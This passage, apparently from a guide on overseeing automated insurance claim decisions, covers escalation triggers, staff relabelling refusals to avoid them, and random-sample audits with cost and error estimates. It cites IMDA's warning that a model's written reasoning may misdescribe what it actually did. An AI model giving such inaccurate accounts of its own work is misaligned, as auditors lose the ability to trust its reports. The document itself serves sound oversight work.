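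The insurer can make the trigger harder to avoid by adding up all amounts from the same event and by basing the trigger on the letter and payment instead of the label staff chose. It should also compare the labels from before and after it introduces the trigger. If fraud refusals fall from 400 to 150 a year while refusals for "insufficient evidence" rise by 250, staff are probably making the same decisions under a different label.

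An earlier approval can also let a decision bypass a trigger. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already approved but contains something suspicious. If a manager approves a fraud rule for travel claims, the insurer's system should likewise require new approval before anyone applies it to home claims.

### Checking the decisions nobody escalated

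The insurer has reviewed 8,740 decisions, and about 91,260 others have taken effect without review. It can estimate how many of those were missed escalations by drawing 1,000 at random and asking experienced reviewers whether each should have gone to a person. At £20 per decision, this costs £20,000.

Suppose the reviewers find 12 missed escalations, or 1.2% of the sample. The estimate for the year would then be about 1,100, but because of sampling error the true number is probably between 600 and 1,900. Even if the reviewers found none, there could be more than 270 in the year.

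The insurer can then measure how well its triggers perform. If 5,000 of the 8,740 escalated decisions needed a person, the triggers caught 82% of the about 6,100 decisions that did. The other 3,740 reviews were unnecessary, so the insurer may be able to narrow one trigger while it widens another.

Every two weeks, a reviewer at Dayos examines a cross-section of its automated tickets, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. The insurer would do better to select files at random than to have a manager choose them. Its auditors should judge each file before they see the software's reasoning, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what it did. The insurer can check a larger share of refusals than of payments, since wrong refusals do more harm. But if it samples refusals at ten times the rate, it has to count each error it finds among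 the payments ten times when it estimates the total number of errors.

The audit also needs monthly figures for refusals, labels and wording, to catch changes that no single file shows.

Before changing any threshold, the insurer should sort the 12 missed cases by the step that failed. If nine of them were mislabelled fraud refusals, a stricter confidence threshold would add thousands of reviews and probably catch few of the nine, while a trigger based on the text of the refusal letter could catch most of them.
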